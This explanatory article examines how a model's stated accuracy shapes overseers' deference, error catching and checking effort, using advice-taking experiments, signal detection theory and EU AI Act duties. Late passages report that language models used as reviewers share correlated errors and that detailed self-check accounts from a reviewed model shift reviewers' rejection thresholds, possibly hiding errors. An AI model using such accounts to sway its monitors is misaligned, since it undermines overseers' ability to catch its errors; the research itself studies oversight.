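# How a Model's Stated Reliability Affects the People Who Check Its Work

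## Advice-taking experiments and how they measure deference

People who check an AI model's work usually hear something beforehand about how reliable the model is. For example, a manager at an insurance company might tell a claims reviewer that the company's new model is 95% accurate, then give her a hundred of its decisions to review. The reviewer is the model's *overseer*, the person who accepts, corrects or rejects its outputs. The manager's claim is a *reliability statement*, which is anything an overseer learns in advance about how often a model is right or wrong.

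The manager wants the reviewer to approve good decisions without redoing all the work, and to stop bad ones. Telling the reviewer that the model is right 95% of the time helps with the first task, since a model that is nearly always right is of little use to people who ignore it. Its effect on how well she stops bad decisions is harder to predict. If she expects five errors in a hundred, she might check each decision less carefully, or she might check just as carefully but want stronger evidence before she objects.

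Much of the evidence comes from advice-taking experiments, which psychologists have run for about three decades. Most of these experiments measured *deference*, and far fewer measured whether people caught errors. Deference here means changing one's answer to the model's, or accepting its output, because the model gave it.

### Where the figure comes from

The 95% in the example is a *stated accuracy*, the share of correct outputs the overseer is told to expect. The share she later sees in her own work or in feedback is the *observed accuracy*, which may differ. A stated accuracy usually comes from the developer, who runs the model on test cases with known answers and publishes an evaluation report with the share it got right. The company that deploys the model may then copy the number into its training material for overseers. Overseers also get accuracy figures from a product's instructions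 for use, where European law will soon require one.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 15 requires providers to declare their systems' levels of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to state the accuracy users can expect, any known circumstances that might change it and, where appropriate, how the system performs on particular groups of people.

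Article 14 requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the start at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and attributes the longer delay mainly to technical standards not being ready.

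It is also unclear how anyone would check compliance with the duty on awareness of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists human oversight among the requirements that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness duty hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, because a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause over-reliance. A provider could print a high accuracy figure and a warning about over-reliance on the same page, and Articles 13 to 15 do not explicitly require anyone to find out how many errors overseers catch after reading both.

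### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard experiment on advice has two roles. The *judge* makes the decision, and the *advisor* supplies an opinion that the judge may use or ignore. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced this arrangement in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. It let researchers study advice apart from group discussion, where everyone contributes and no one is clearly responsible for the decision.

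In the usual version, the judge first answers a question alone. Suppose the question is what percentage of a country's land is forest, and she answers 40. She then sees the advisor's answer, 60, perhaps with a line about who the advisor is. Finally, she answers again and can repeat her first answer, copy the advice or give a different number. The experimenter often pays for accurate final answers to give her a reason to take the advice seriously.

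Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, ran a typical advice-taking experiment with several advisors. Students estimated the dates of 24 historical events. They then saw each question again, along with their own first answer and two, four or eight estimates that the computer drew at random from a pool of 90 by other students. They did not learn the correct dates during the experiment. They earned 25 cents for each final estimate with a smaller than average error. Using the advice made their estimates considerably more accurate, though they tended to disregard the estimates furthest from their own.

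Because the judge answers twice, the experimenter can calculate how far the advice moved her. The *weight of advice* is

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If the judge in the forest example finishes at 45, she has moved a quarter of the way from her first answer to the advice, so her weight of advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.25. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who copies it scores 1. A few people overshoot the advice or move away from it, and researchers commonly count overshooting as 1 and moving away as 0. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, because the denominator is zero.

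In advice-taking experiments, people typically move too little towards the advice they receive. In a 1997 experiment by Harvey and Fischer, described by Yaniv and Milyavsky, judges shifted about 20–30% of the way towards the advisor. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger measured the weight that decision makers gave to advice in three studies. They found that people discounted advice relative to their own opinion, and named this pattern *egocentric discounting*. They also found that advisors could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

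Whether a judge gives advice too little weight depends on what weight would minimize her error. Suppose the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, with independent errors of variance σ² each and no shared bias. If the judge gives the advice weight *w*, her final answer has an error variance of ((1 − *w*)² + *w*²)σ². This is smallest at *w* = 0.5, a plain average of the two answers, which halves her original variance. At *w* = 0.3 it is 0.58σ², so a judge who moves 30% of the way toward the advice still gets most of the available benefit.

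However, an average weight of advice of 0.3 can come from seven judges who ignore the advice and three who copy it. None of the ten has reduced her expected error, since each has picked one of two equally good answers. *Seeking advice* cites several experiments in which people combined their own estimate with the advice in only some cases. A mean weight of advice is therefore best read alongside the spread of individual scores.

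Yaniv and Milyavsky repeat Yaniv's earlier explanation for why people discount advice. The judge knows the reasons behind her own answer but can't see the advisor's, so her own answer looks better supported even when an outsider would rate the two equally. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting as a sensible habit that people bring from outside the laboratory, where trusting too readily can do them serious harm. It accepts that participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice.

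### Advice from an algorithm

The advisors in those experiments were mostly human. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people treat the same advice differently when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm.

In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound short of the truth. Some were told that the number came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people. The weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm group and 0.30 for the human group. The gap was similar when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to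 predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

In a further experiment with 671 people, participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a peer's, but gave both too little. Some read that their advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, and others read that it came from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. Averaging makes sense with a single peer, so the right weight was 0.5, and participants gave 0.24. One's own guess adds almost nothing to the pooled judgment of 314 people, so the right weight for the algorithm was close to 1, and participants gave 0.34. The shortfall was therefore larger for the algorithm.

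Logg and colleagues asked 301 online participants and 70 people who worked in US national security to estimate one weight and make three forecasts, two of them geopolitical. Unlike the lay participants, the professionals discounted advice heavily whatever its source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay participants. Many overseers are specialists in the work they review, so results from lay participants may not predict how they treat advice.

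The participants in these experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err. The results also cover only people's acceptance of advice. The advice was nearly always good (one exception gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened), so participants had few errors to catch, and those who deferred more generally became more accurate.

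### Agreement and switching

Weight of advice can be calculated only when judgments are numerical. Many decisions that overseers make are closer to yes or no, such as whether to approve a claim or merge code. For these, researchers count how often the judge's final answer matches the model's.

Suppose a judge answers 50 yes-or-no questions alone and then sees a model's answers. Her first answers match the model's on 30 questions and differ on 20. She then changes 8 of those 20. Her *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which she adopted the model's answer, is 8/20, or 40%. Her *agreement fraction*, the share of her final answers that match the model's, is 38/50, or 76%.

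The agreement fraction makes her look much more deferential than she was. She would have scored 60% without reading the advice, because her own answers often matched the model's. The switch fraction removes that overlap, though readers have to check how each study defines it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers on how people rely on AI advice, describes it as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. With all 50 decisions in the denominator, she scores 16%.

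Neither fraction depends on who was right. Suppose the model was correct in 12 of the 20 disagreements and the judge was correct in the other 8. Her switch fraction is 40% whether her eight switches all fell among the 12, so that she fixed eight of her own mistakes, or all fell among the 8, so that she gave up eight correct answers.

One remedy, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues, is to score the two groups of disagreements separately. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases where the judge switched to the model's answer, out of those where she was initially wrong and the model was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share where she kept her own answer, out of those where she was initially right and the model was wrong. A judge who switched in 6 of the 12 cases where the model was right and 2 of the 8 where it was wrong would score 50% on the first measure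 and 75% on the second. Ten of the 22 papers used the first measure and nine used the second.

### Counting the errors that an overseer catches

The insurance reviewer has finished reviewing her hundred decisions. This batch was harder than the developer's test set, and the model got 90 right and 10 wrong. She accepted 88 of the right decisions and 7 of the wrong ones.

She agreed with the model 95% of the time, exactly the share her manager told her to expect to be right. That number alone might reassure a manager, even though she stopped only 3 of the 10 wrong decisions. Her *catch rate*, the share of the model's wrong outputs that she rejected or corrected, is therefore 30%. Her *false alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs that she rejected, is 2 out of 90, or 2.2%. Of the 95 decisions she let through, 7 are wrong, so her review cut the error rate among accepted decisions from 10%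 to about 7.4%.

The agreement fraction could not have shown this, because it depends only on how many outputs she rejected. The first three overseers in the table below review the same batch, and each rejects five decisions.

| Overseer | Right outputs accepted (of 90) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) | Agreement | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer in the example | 88 | 7 | 95% | 30% | 2.2% |
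| Rejects only correct outputs | 85 | 10 | 95% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Rejects only wrong outputs | 90 | 5 | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Objects more often, mostly with reason | 86 | 2 | 88% | 80% | 4.4% |

In this batch, an overseer who agrees with the model 95% of the time could catch anywhere from 0% to 50% of its errors. The overseer in the last row catches the most errors but agrees with the model least, so the company would have ranked her last if it had rewarded agreement.

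A study has to report the false alarm rate alongside the catch rate, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error but is useless. With both rates, an analyst can also distinguish the overseer's *sensitivity*, which is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, and her *criterion*, which is how much evidence of error she requires before she objects.

Researchers who study how people use AI often call these mistakes *over-reliance*, which is accepting wrong outputs, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting correct ones that would have helped. The reviewer over-relied on 7 of the 10 wrong decisions. She under-relied on 2 of the 90 correct ones, provided that accepting those two would have led to a better result than what she did instead. Of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance. The most common measure,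 used in 16 papers, was the accuracy of the final decisions. Accuracy can hide over-reliance, because an overseer who accepts all hundred decisions in this example still scores 90%.

A reviewer can miss a model's error without deferring to the model. If she would have made the same mistake working alone, the model's advice did not cause it. Raees and Papangelis show that an older research tradition counts this case as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. Leaving it out makes sense for a researcher who wants to isolate the influence of advice. But the insurance company's customer gets a wrong decision whether or not the reviewer deferred, and the catch rate includes the missed error.

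Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of error detection. A typical questionnaire asks people how much they trust a system and produces one score per person, which gives no information about the outputs they accepted. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system that happens to agree with them. People can also distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. If a new briefing raises the reviewer's trust score from 4 to 6 out of 7, her manager learns something about her attitude, but her catch rate might have gone up, gone down or stayed at 30%.

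### When the overseer has no answer of her own

In advice experiments, the judge usually answers before seeing the advice, which is not how most oversight works, and this difference affects nearly every number above. The reviewer at the insurance company finds the model's decision already in the file, and she may never work out what she would have decided without it. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants answer before they saw the advice and only four showed the advice from the start (some papers did both).

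Weight of advice and the switch fraction can be calculated only if the overseer gives an answer before seeing the model's, which a company could ask them to do. Calculating the catch rate and the false alarm rate does not require an initial answer, but someone must establish which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work that information is often missing or late.

Egocentric discounting may not carry over to overseers either. If people keep their own answers because they know the reasons behind them, as Yaniv suggests, an overseer without an answer has nothing to keep and sees only the model's case. This is an inference from Yaniv's explanation, not an experimental result. Still, the advice literature doesn't justify assuming that overseers are naturally too sceptical and that a high accuracy figure will merely correct them.

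One experiment by Logg and colleagues comes closer to the overseer's position. Participants had to estimate where a US state ranked for departing airline passengers, and more accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. Before they made any estimate or saw any information about the state, they chose whose answer would set their bonus. Given a choice between an algorithm's answer and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, and 66% still chose it over their own. They had read that thoughtful analysts had built a "sophisticated model", but they had no figure for its accuracy.

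## Working out how much deference a reliability figure warrants

Accepting a wrong output can be reasonable if the model is usually right and the error looks like any other output. The usual definition of over-reliance ignores this, because it counts every wrong output an overseer accepts. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition mixes up two problems, misjudging how often the model is right and failing to use the evidence in a particular case. They propose comparing the overseer with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

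A rational overseer's response to an accuracy figure depends on how accurate she is alone, whether she and the model tend to make the same mistakes, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how long checking takes. A reliability statement usually includes none of this information. The calculations below for numerical and yes-or-no answers cover how much advice she should accept, and the later ones cover how many errors she should expect to catch.

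### Numerical estimates

Suppose a judge's own estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points around the truth and her advisor's have a standard deviation of 5. Neither is biased, and their errors are independent, so the size of one person's error gives no clue to the other's. If she gives the advice weight *w*, the error variance of her final answer is

(1 − *w*)²σh² + *w*²σa²,

where σh² is her own error variance and σa² is the advisor's. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight:

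*w* = σh² / (σh² + σa²).

In this example the weight on the advice is 100/125, or 0.8, so she should move four-fifths of the way toward it. Her standard deviation then falls from 10 to about 4.5, slightly below the advisor's 5. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, traces this way of weighting two forecasts to Bates and Granger in 1969.

The best weight depends on the judge's accuracy as much as the advisor's. A judge whose own standard deviation is 2.5 should give the same advisor a weight of only 0.2. A statement that a model is typically within 5 points of the truth therefore warrants heavy deference from one person and very little from a more accurate one.

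Judges rarely know the ratio of the two variances exactly. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out how much accuracy they lose by misjudging it. Let *m* be the true ratio σa²/σh², and let *p* be the factor by which the judge gets it wrong, with *p* above 1 if she overrates herself. The share of her original error variance that remains after she takes the advice is

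*m*(1 + *p*²*m*) / (1 + *pm*)².

In the example, *m* is 0.25. A judge who knows this reduces her variance to 20% of its original value. If she overrates herself threefold, she gives the advice a weight of 0.57 and her variance falls to 27%. If she overrates the advisor threefold, it falls to 22%. A plain average would reduce it to 31%, and copying the advice would reduce it to 25%. Fairly large mistakes about relative skill therefore add little variance here, and Bednarik and Schultze conclude that imperfect weighting beats averaging unless the difference in skill is small or hard to detect.

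The discounting that psychologists see in experiments can reduce accuracy much more. A judge who moves the typical 30% toward this advisor keeps 51% of her original variance. She would choose a 30% weight if she had misjudged the ratio by a factor of about nine.

### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, since people and models often learn from the same sources. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors, the best weight on the advice becomes

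*w* = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa).

Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives this formula for combining measurements in physics. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the advisor's 5, a correlation of 0.3 between them raises the best weight on the advice from 0.8 to 0.89. At 0.5 the weight reaches 1, and the judge should copy the advice. Above 0.5 she should move past the advice, away from her own estimate, because the gap between the two estimates is a clue to the direction of their shared error. That would be rash in practice, since Lista warns that results in this range depend heavily on knowing the correlation accurately.

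If the judge's and advisor's errors are positively correlated, the less accurate of the two should get less weight than if their errors were independent. If the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 5 and the advisor's 10, a correlation of 0.3 would cut the best weight on the advice from 0.2 to about 0.1. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5, but averaging removes less error.

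Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's errors and large language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling the models to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder also studied a decision-maker who does not know how accurate the AI's predictions are. She can be sure of gaining from the AI only if the shared error is below a limit, and that limit rises with the lowest accuracy she can safely assume. A credible accuracy figure can therefore justify using advice she would otherwise have been right to ignore.

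People may also fail to notice that they and the AI have drawn on some of the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent and so counts the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, she makes worse decisions than she would without it.

### Yes-or-no answers

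For yes-or-no questions, the useful number is how often the model is right when it and the overseer disagree. Suppose an overseer working alone is right 75% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The model is right and she is wrong in 0.90 × 0.25, or 22.5%, of cases. She is right and the model is wrong in 0.75 × 0.10, or 7.5%. They therefore disagree in 30% of cases, and the model is right in 22.5/30, or 75%, of those.

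If *a* is the model's accuracy and *h* is the overseer's, the model's share of correct answers in disagreements is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

For a model that is right 99% of the time, this comes to 97%.

An overseer who knows only these two accuracies and wants as many correct answers as possible should adopt the model's answer whenever it differs from hers, even if the model is right only 76% of the time. Her ideal switch fraction is then 100%, and she catches none of the model's errors.

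To add anything, she has to know something about the particular case. Suppose she is 95% sure of one answer, and her confidence is calibrated, meaning that she is right in 95% of such cases. The odds in her favor are 19 to 1, against 9 to 1 for the model with 90% accuracy, so she is right in 19 of every 28 such disagreements and should keep her answer. Against the 99% model, she is right in only 16% of them and should switch. If errors are independent, the rule is to overrule the model only when her confidence in her own answer exceeds the model's accuracy. (That accuracy may itself differ between types of task.)

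Agreement between the overseer and the model is less reassuring when they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the overseer and the 90% model are both wrong in 2.5% of cases, and when they agree they are right 96% of the time. If they are both wrong in 5% of cases (an error correlation of about 0.19), they are right 93% of the time when they agree. The overseer would also disagree with only half of the model's errors, compared with three-quarters if errors were independent.

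Overseers that are language models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 between pairs of ten language models acting as judges. The ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. A company that uses one strong model to check another may therefore get less independent review than it expects.

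### How much evidence an objection needs

Many overseers read the model's output without forming their own answer, and notice varying amounts of evidence that something is wrong with it. Signal detection theory describes this kind of judgment, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs.

In the standard version, every output produces some evidence of error. Wrong outputs produce more on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, and each follows a normal distribution with the same spread. The overseer's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion is the amount of evidence above which she flags an output as wrong. Lowering it catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

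Both can be estimated from the catch rate and the false alarm rate. With *z* as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas

d′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½[*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)],

where *c* is the criterion's distance above the midpoint between the two averages. The insurance reviewer, with a catch rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 2.2%, has a d′ of about 1.5 and a *c* of about 1.3.

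The best place for the criterion follows from the model's accuracy and the costs of the two mistakes. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the general result. For an overseer, it means that she should object when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong output than from a correct one by a factor of at least

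[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 4 for a model with 80% accuracy and 99 for a model with 99% accuracy. Dividing the threshold's natural logarithm by d′ gives the criterion's distance above the midpoint of the evidence scale. For an overseer with a d′ of 1.5 and a model with 80% accuracy, that distance is ln(4)/1.5, or 0.92. Wrong outputs average 0.75 above the midpoint, so 43% of them exceed her criterion.

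The table gives the results for the same overseer at four levels of accuracy. In each row she minimizes the total cost of mistakes.

| Model's accuracy | Threshold, equal costs | Catch rate, equal costs | False alarm rate, equal costs | Catch rate, miss costs 20 times as much | False alarm rate, miss costs 20 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 43% | 4.7% | 97% | 63% |
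| 90% | 9 | 24% | 1.3% | 90% | 41% |
| 95% | 19 | 11% | 0.3% | 78% | 24% |
| 99% | 99 | 1% | under 0.01% | 38% | 3.5% |

If missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct output, her catch rate falls from 43% to 1% as the model improves, even though she is just as able to recognize an error and reasons correctly. The number of errors that get past her also falls, from 114 to about 10 per thousand outputs, because the model makes fewer of them. But her review is almost worthless when the model is 99% accurate.

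How bad a miss is relative to a false alarm matters as much as the model's accuracy. If a miss is 20 times as bad, she should catch 38% of the 99% model's errors. She will then raise about nine false alarms for each error she catches, and a company that discourages false alarms will push her back toward catching nothing. If her briefing states the accuracy but not how much worse a miss is, she has to guess the second of the formula's two inputs.

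The insurance reviewer's two rates imply a threshold of about 6.6. Her manager had told her that the model was 95% accurate, which would put the threshold at 19 if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. If she believed him and set her threshold well, she was treating a miss as about three times as bad as a false alarm.

A single accuracy figure can also hide that some of the model's verdicts are more reliable than others. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out that once an automated aid has given its verdict, the overseer should use the probability conditional on that verdict. If the insurance model approves 800 claims, 784 correctly, and denies 200, 166 correctly, it is 95% accurate overall, but the odds that it is right are 49 to 1 for an approval and about 5 to 1 for a denial. The reviewer should therefore demand about ten times as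 much evidence to object to an approval as to object to a denial.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that when language models act as overseers, their criterion for rejecting work can move while their ability to spot errors hardly changes. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some of the recommendations came with an account of how the recommending model had checked its work. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whatever the account. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible overseer rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The overseers could always see the evidence that exposed each error, so the experiment could not show whether such accounts help to conceal errors that are harder to find.

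### When checking is worth the effort

The table assumes that the overseer examines every output equally closely. In practice she can choose how much effort to put in, and a check pays only if

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes six minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each error found saves 300 minutes of later work. If the model is 95% accurate, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 300 = 12 minutes, so it is worth doing. At 99% accuracy it isn't worth doing, because it saves only 2.4 minutes on average, less than the six it takes. The break-even point is 97.5% accuracy, or an error rate of 2.5%.

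Checks also vary in depth. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes early checks that catch obvious errors and deeper checks, such as redoing a calculation, that take more and more effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the best amount of checking when each additional minute has a constant chance of revealing an error that is still hidden. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to sort out if missed. Checking is then not worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%.

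Above that level, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 16 minutes per output for a model with 80% accuracy, 9 minutes at 95% and less than one minute at 99%. The overseer then catches 96%, 83% and 15% of the errors, respectively. In all three cases, 0.85% of outputs are wrong and get through. A better model saves the overseer time, but it does not make the final work more accurate until checking stops being worthwhile.

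Lijo's model also estimates how much time is lost when an accuracy figure is wrong. If the overseer believes that the model she is checking is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate, she saves about 12 minutes per output, but the company is about 33 minutes worse off once it has dealt with the additional errors. If she believes it is 90% accurate when it is 99% accurate, the company loses about 7 minutes. Overstating accuracy therefore wastes much more time than understating it by the same factor, at least when a missed error takes as long to deal with as it does in this example. Lijo's model leaves out false alarms, which would increase the time lost to excessive suspicion.

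A company that wants overseers to skip the check needs good evidence for its reliability figure. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

These calculations assume that the same person spends the time checking and bears the loss from errors. The reviewer spends the time, but the company or its customers usually bear the loss. If missed errors have no consequences for the reviewer, it is rational for her to check nothing, however inaccurate the model is.

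### Comparing overseers with a rational decision-maker

Guo and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a way to score experiments. They measure her reliance by the switch fraction, so she has to answer before she sees the model's output. They then compare her results with two reference points:

- The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the model or always following the person, whichever is better.
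- The *rational benchmark* is the score of someone who chooses between the two answers case by case and makes the best possible use of the available information.

The gap between these two scores is the most that combining the person and the model could add. An overseer can lose part of that gain by following the model too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. She can also lose part of it by following the model at the right rate but in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*.

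The judge from section 1 switched to the model's answer in 6 of the 12 disagreements where the model was right and 2 of the 8 where it was wrong. She ended with 12 correct answers out of 20, as many as she would have had by always following the model. Suppose a careful reader could have used the case files to divide the disagreements into ten where the model had a 90% chance of being right and ten where it had a 30% chance. That reader would follow the model only in the first ten and expect 16 correct answers. If limited to eight switches, as many as the judge made, the reader would expect 14.4. The judge therefore fell four short of the careful reader's 16, 1.6 because she switched too rarely (reliance loss) and 2.4 because she switched in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

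Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues, who ran that experiment, suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

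In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some saw the AI's answer with the AI's accuracy figure, and others with a heatmap that explained the answer. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group with the accuracy figure, possibly because people who know the model's accuracy can compare it with their own confidence in each case. However, the AI was consistently better than the participants, which left little room for the two together to do better than the AI alone.

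Without this kind of breakdown, it is easy to overestimate how much a reliability statement helps. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that an intervention can raise the accuracy of final decisions just by getting people to accept more of the model's answers. For example, if an overseer of a 90% accurate model overrides a random 20% of its yes-or-no answers, her final decisions are 74% accurate. If a high reliability figure leads her to override only 10%, still at random, her accuracy rises to 82%. She is no better at recognizing errors, and her decisions are still less accurate than the model's own answers.

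### Explaining a lower catch rate

Suppose a company tells one group of reviewers that a model is 80% accurate and another group that it is 99% accurate, then gives both groups the same outputs. The group that heard 80% catches 60% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 11%. The group that heard 99% catches 40%, with a false alarm rate of 4%.

Both groups distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones equally well, with a d′ of about 1.5. The group that heard 99% requires more evidence before objecting, with a threshold of about 4.5 against 2 for the other group. But the odds that an output is correct, based on the figure each group heard, differ by a factor of 25. If mistakes have the same consequences for both groups, the higher figure would have justified a much larger drop in the catch rate. A manager who saw only that the catch rate fell from 60% to 40% might wrongly conclude that these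 reviewers had become too deferential.

If the group that heard 99% had caught 40% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 11%, its d′ would be about 1.0, and a change of criterion could not explain the result. The company would then need records of how the reviewers worked, such as the time they spent and the documents they opened. If the reviewers checked less but caught errors just as well in the outputs they did check, that would suggest they were saving effort. Lijo found this pattern in AI reviewers who had received an understated error rate. Every error they missed was in a line they had not looked up. Whether saving effort was rational depends on how much harm the missed errors caused and how much time the reviewers saved.

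If reviewers opened the same documents for just as long but recognized fewer errors, neither a stricter threshold for flagging errors nor reduced effort explains the drop. The reliability figure has probably changed how they interpret what they read, perhaps by leading them to explain away a discrepancy. That is a distortion, and so is raising the threshold or cutting back on checking by much more than the stated accuracy and the stakes would justify.

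The company also has to find out how accurate the model was on these outputs. The same batch cannot be both 80% and 99% correct, so at least one group of reviewers received a wrong figure. If those reviewers responded rationally to that figure, the company should correct it rather than train them to be more vigilant.

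## Deciding whether to state an accuracy figure: its effect on acceptance

The manager at the insurance company may doubt that the developer's 95% will hold for her claims, and she could leave it out of the briefing. Her reviewers would then form their own idea of how good the model is. Several experiments have compared people who received an accuracy figure with people who received a different one, or none, while the model's outputs stayed the same. Nearly all of this evidence concerns how readily people accept the outputs. Some of it covers the accuracy of their final answers, but none of it covers catch rates.

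### Identical predictions with different accuracy figures

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), the largest of these studies, reports three experiments in which people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. Participants read about a real speed dater and the person they had met, including the dater's ratings of that person's attractiveness, sincerity and other qualities. Participants predicted whether the dater wanted a second meeting, saw the model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer.

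The first experiment had 1,994 participants, all US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each made predictions for the same forty speed dates. One group received no information about the model's accuracy. Each of the other four groups read that the model had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and saw a reminder of this figure with every prediction.

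All five groups saw the same forty predictions, of which 80% were right. Yin and colleagues built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 other speed daters and made identical predictions for the forty dates in the experiment. Each stated figure was therefore true of the test data, but none matched the 80% accuracy on the cases that participants saw.

Participants who read a high accuracy figure switched to the model's prediction more often. Over the first twenty dates, stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in people's switch fractions (η² = 0.061), which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. It accounted for less of the variation in the agreement fraction (3.6%), as expected, since that measure also counts cases where people agreed with the model from the start.

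People who saw no figure, 60%, or 70% behaved much alike, and so did people who saw 90% or 95%. Of the 39 statistically significant differences between pairs of groups, 37 were between these two clusters. This looks like a threshold between 70% and 90%, but Yin and colleagues tested no figures in that range. That 20-point gap is also the widest between neighboring figures in the experiment, so a steady rise in acceptance could have produced much the same pattern.

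Either way, participants reacted little, if at all, to the difference between 90% and 95%. A model with 90% accuracy makes twice as many errors. If reviewers respond as these participants did, a manager who corrects her figure from 95% to 90% should not expect them to become much more careful. (An error rate or a comparison might make the difference clearer.)

Most participants would have done better to follow a model with 70% accuracy whenever they disagreed with it. Of those who read that figure, only about 11% scored above 70% on their own in the first twenty dates. Yet this group did not follow the model measurably more often than people who had no figure. Its members had not yet learned their own scores and may have overestimated them.

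Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4, on top of a flat payment of $1.50. The bonus had no significant effect on switching, and it did not change the effect of the stated accuracy. That makes it less likely that people relied on the figure only because they had no reason to think harder. Yin and colleagues caution that the result might differ when the stakes are much higher, as in a doctor's life-or-death decisions.

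### When observed accuracy differs from the stated figure

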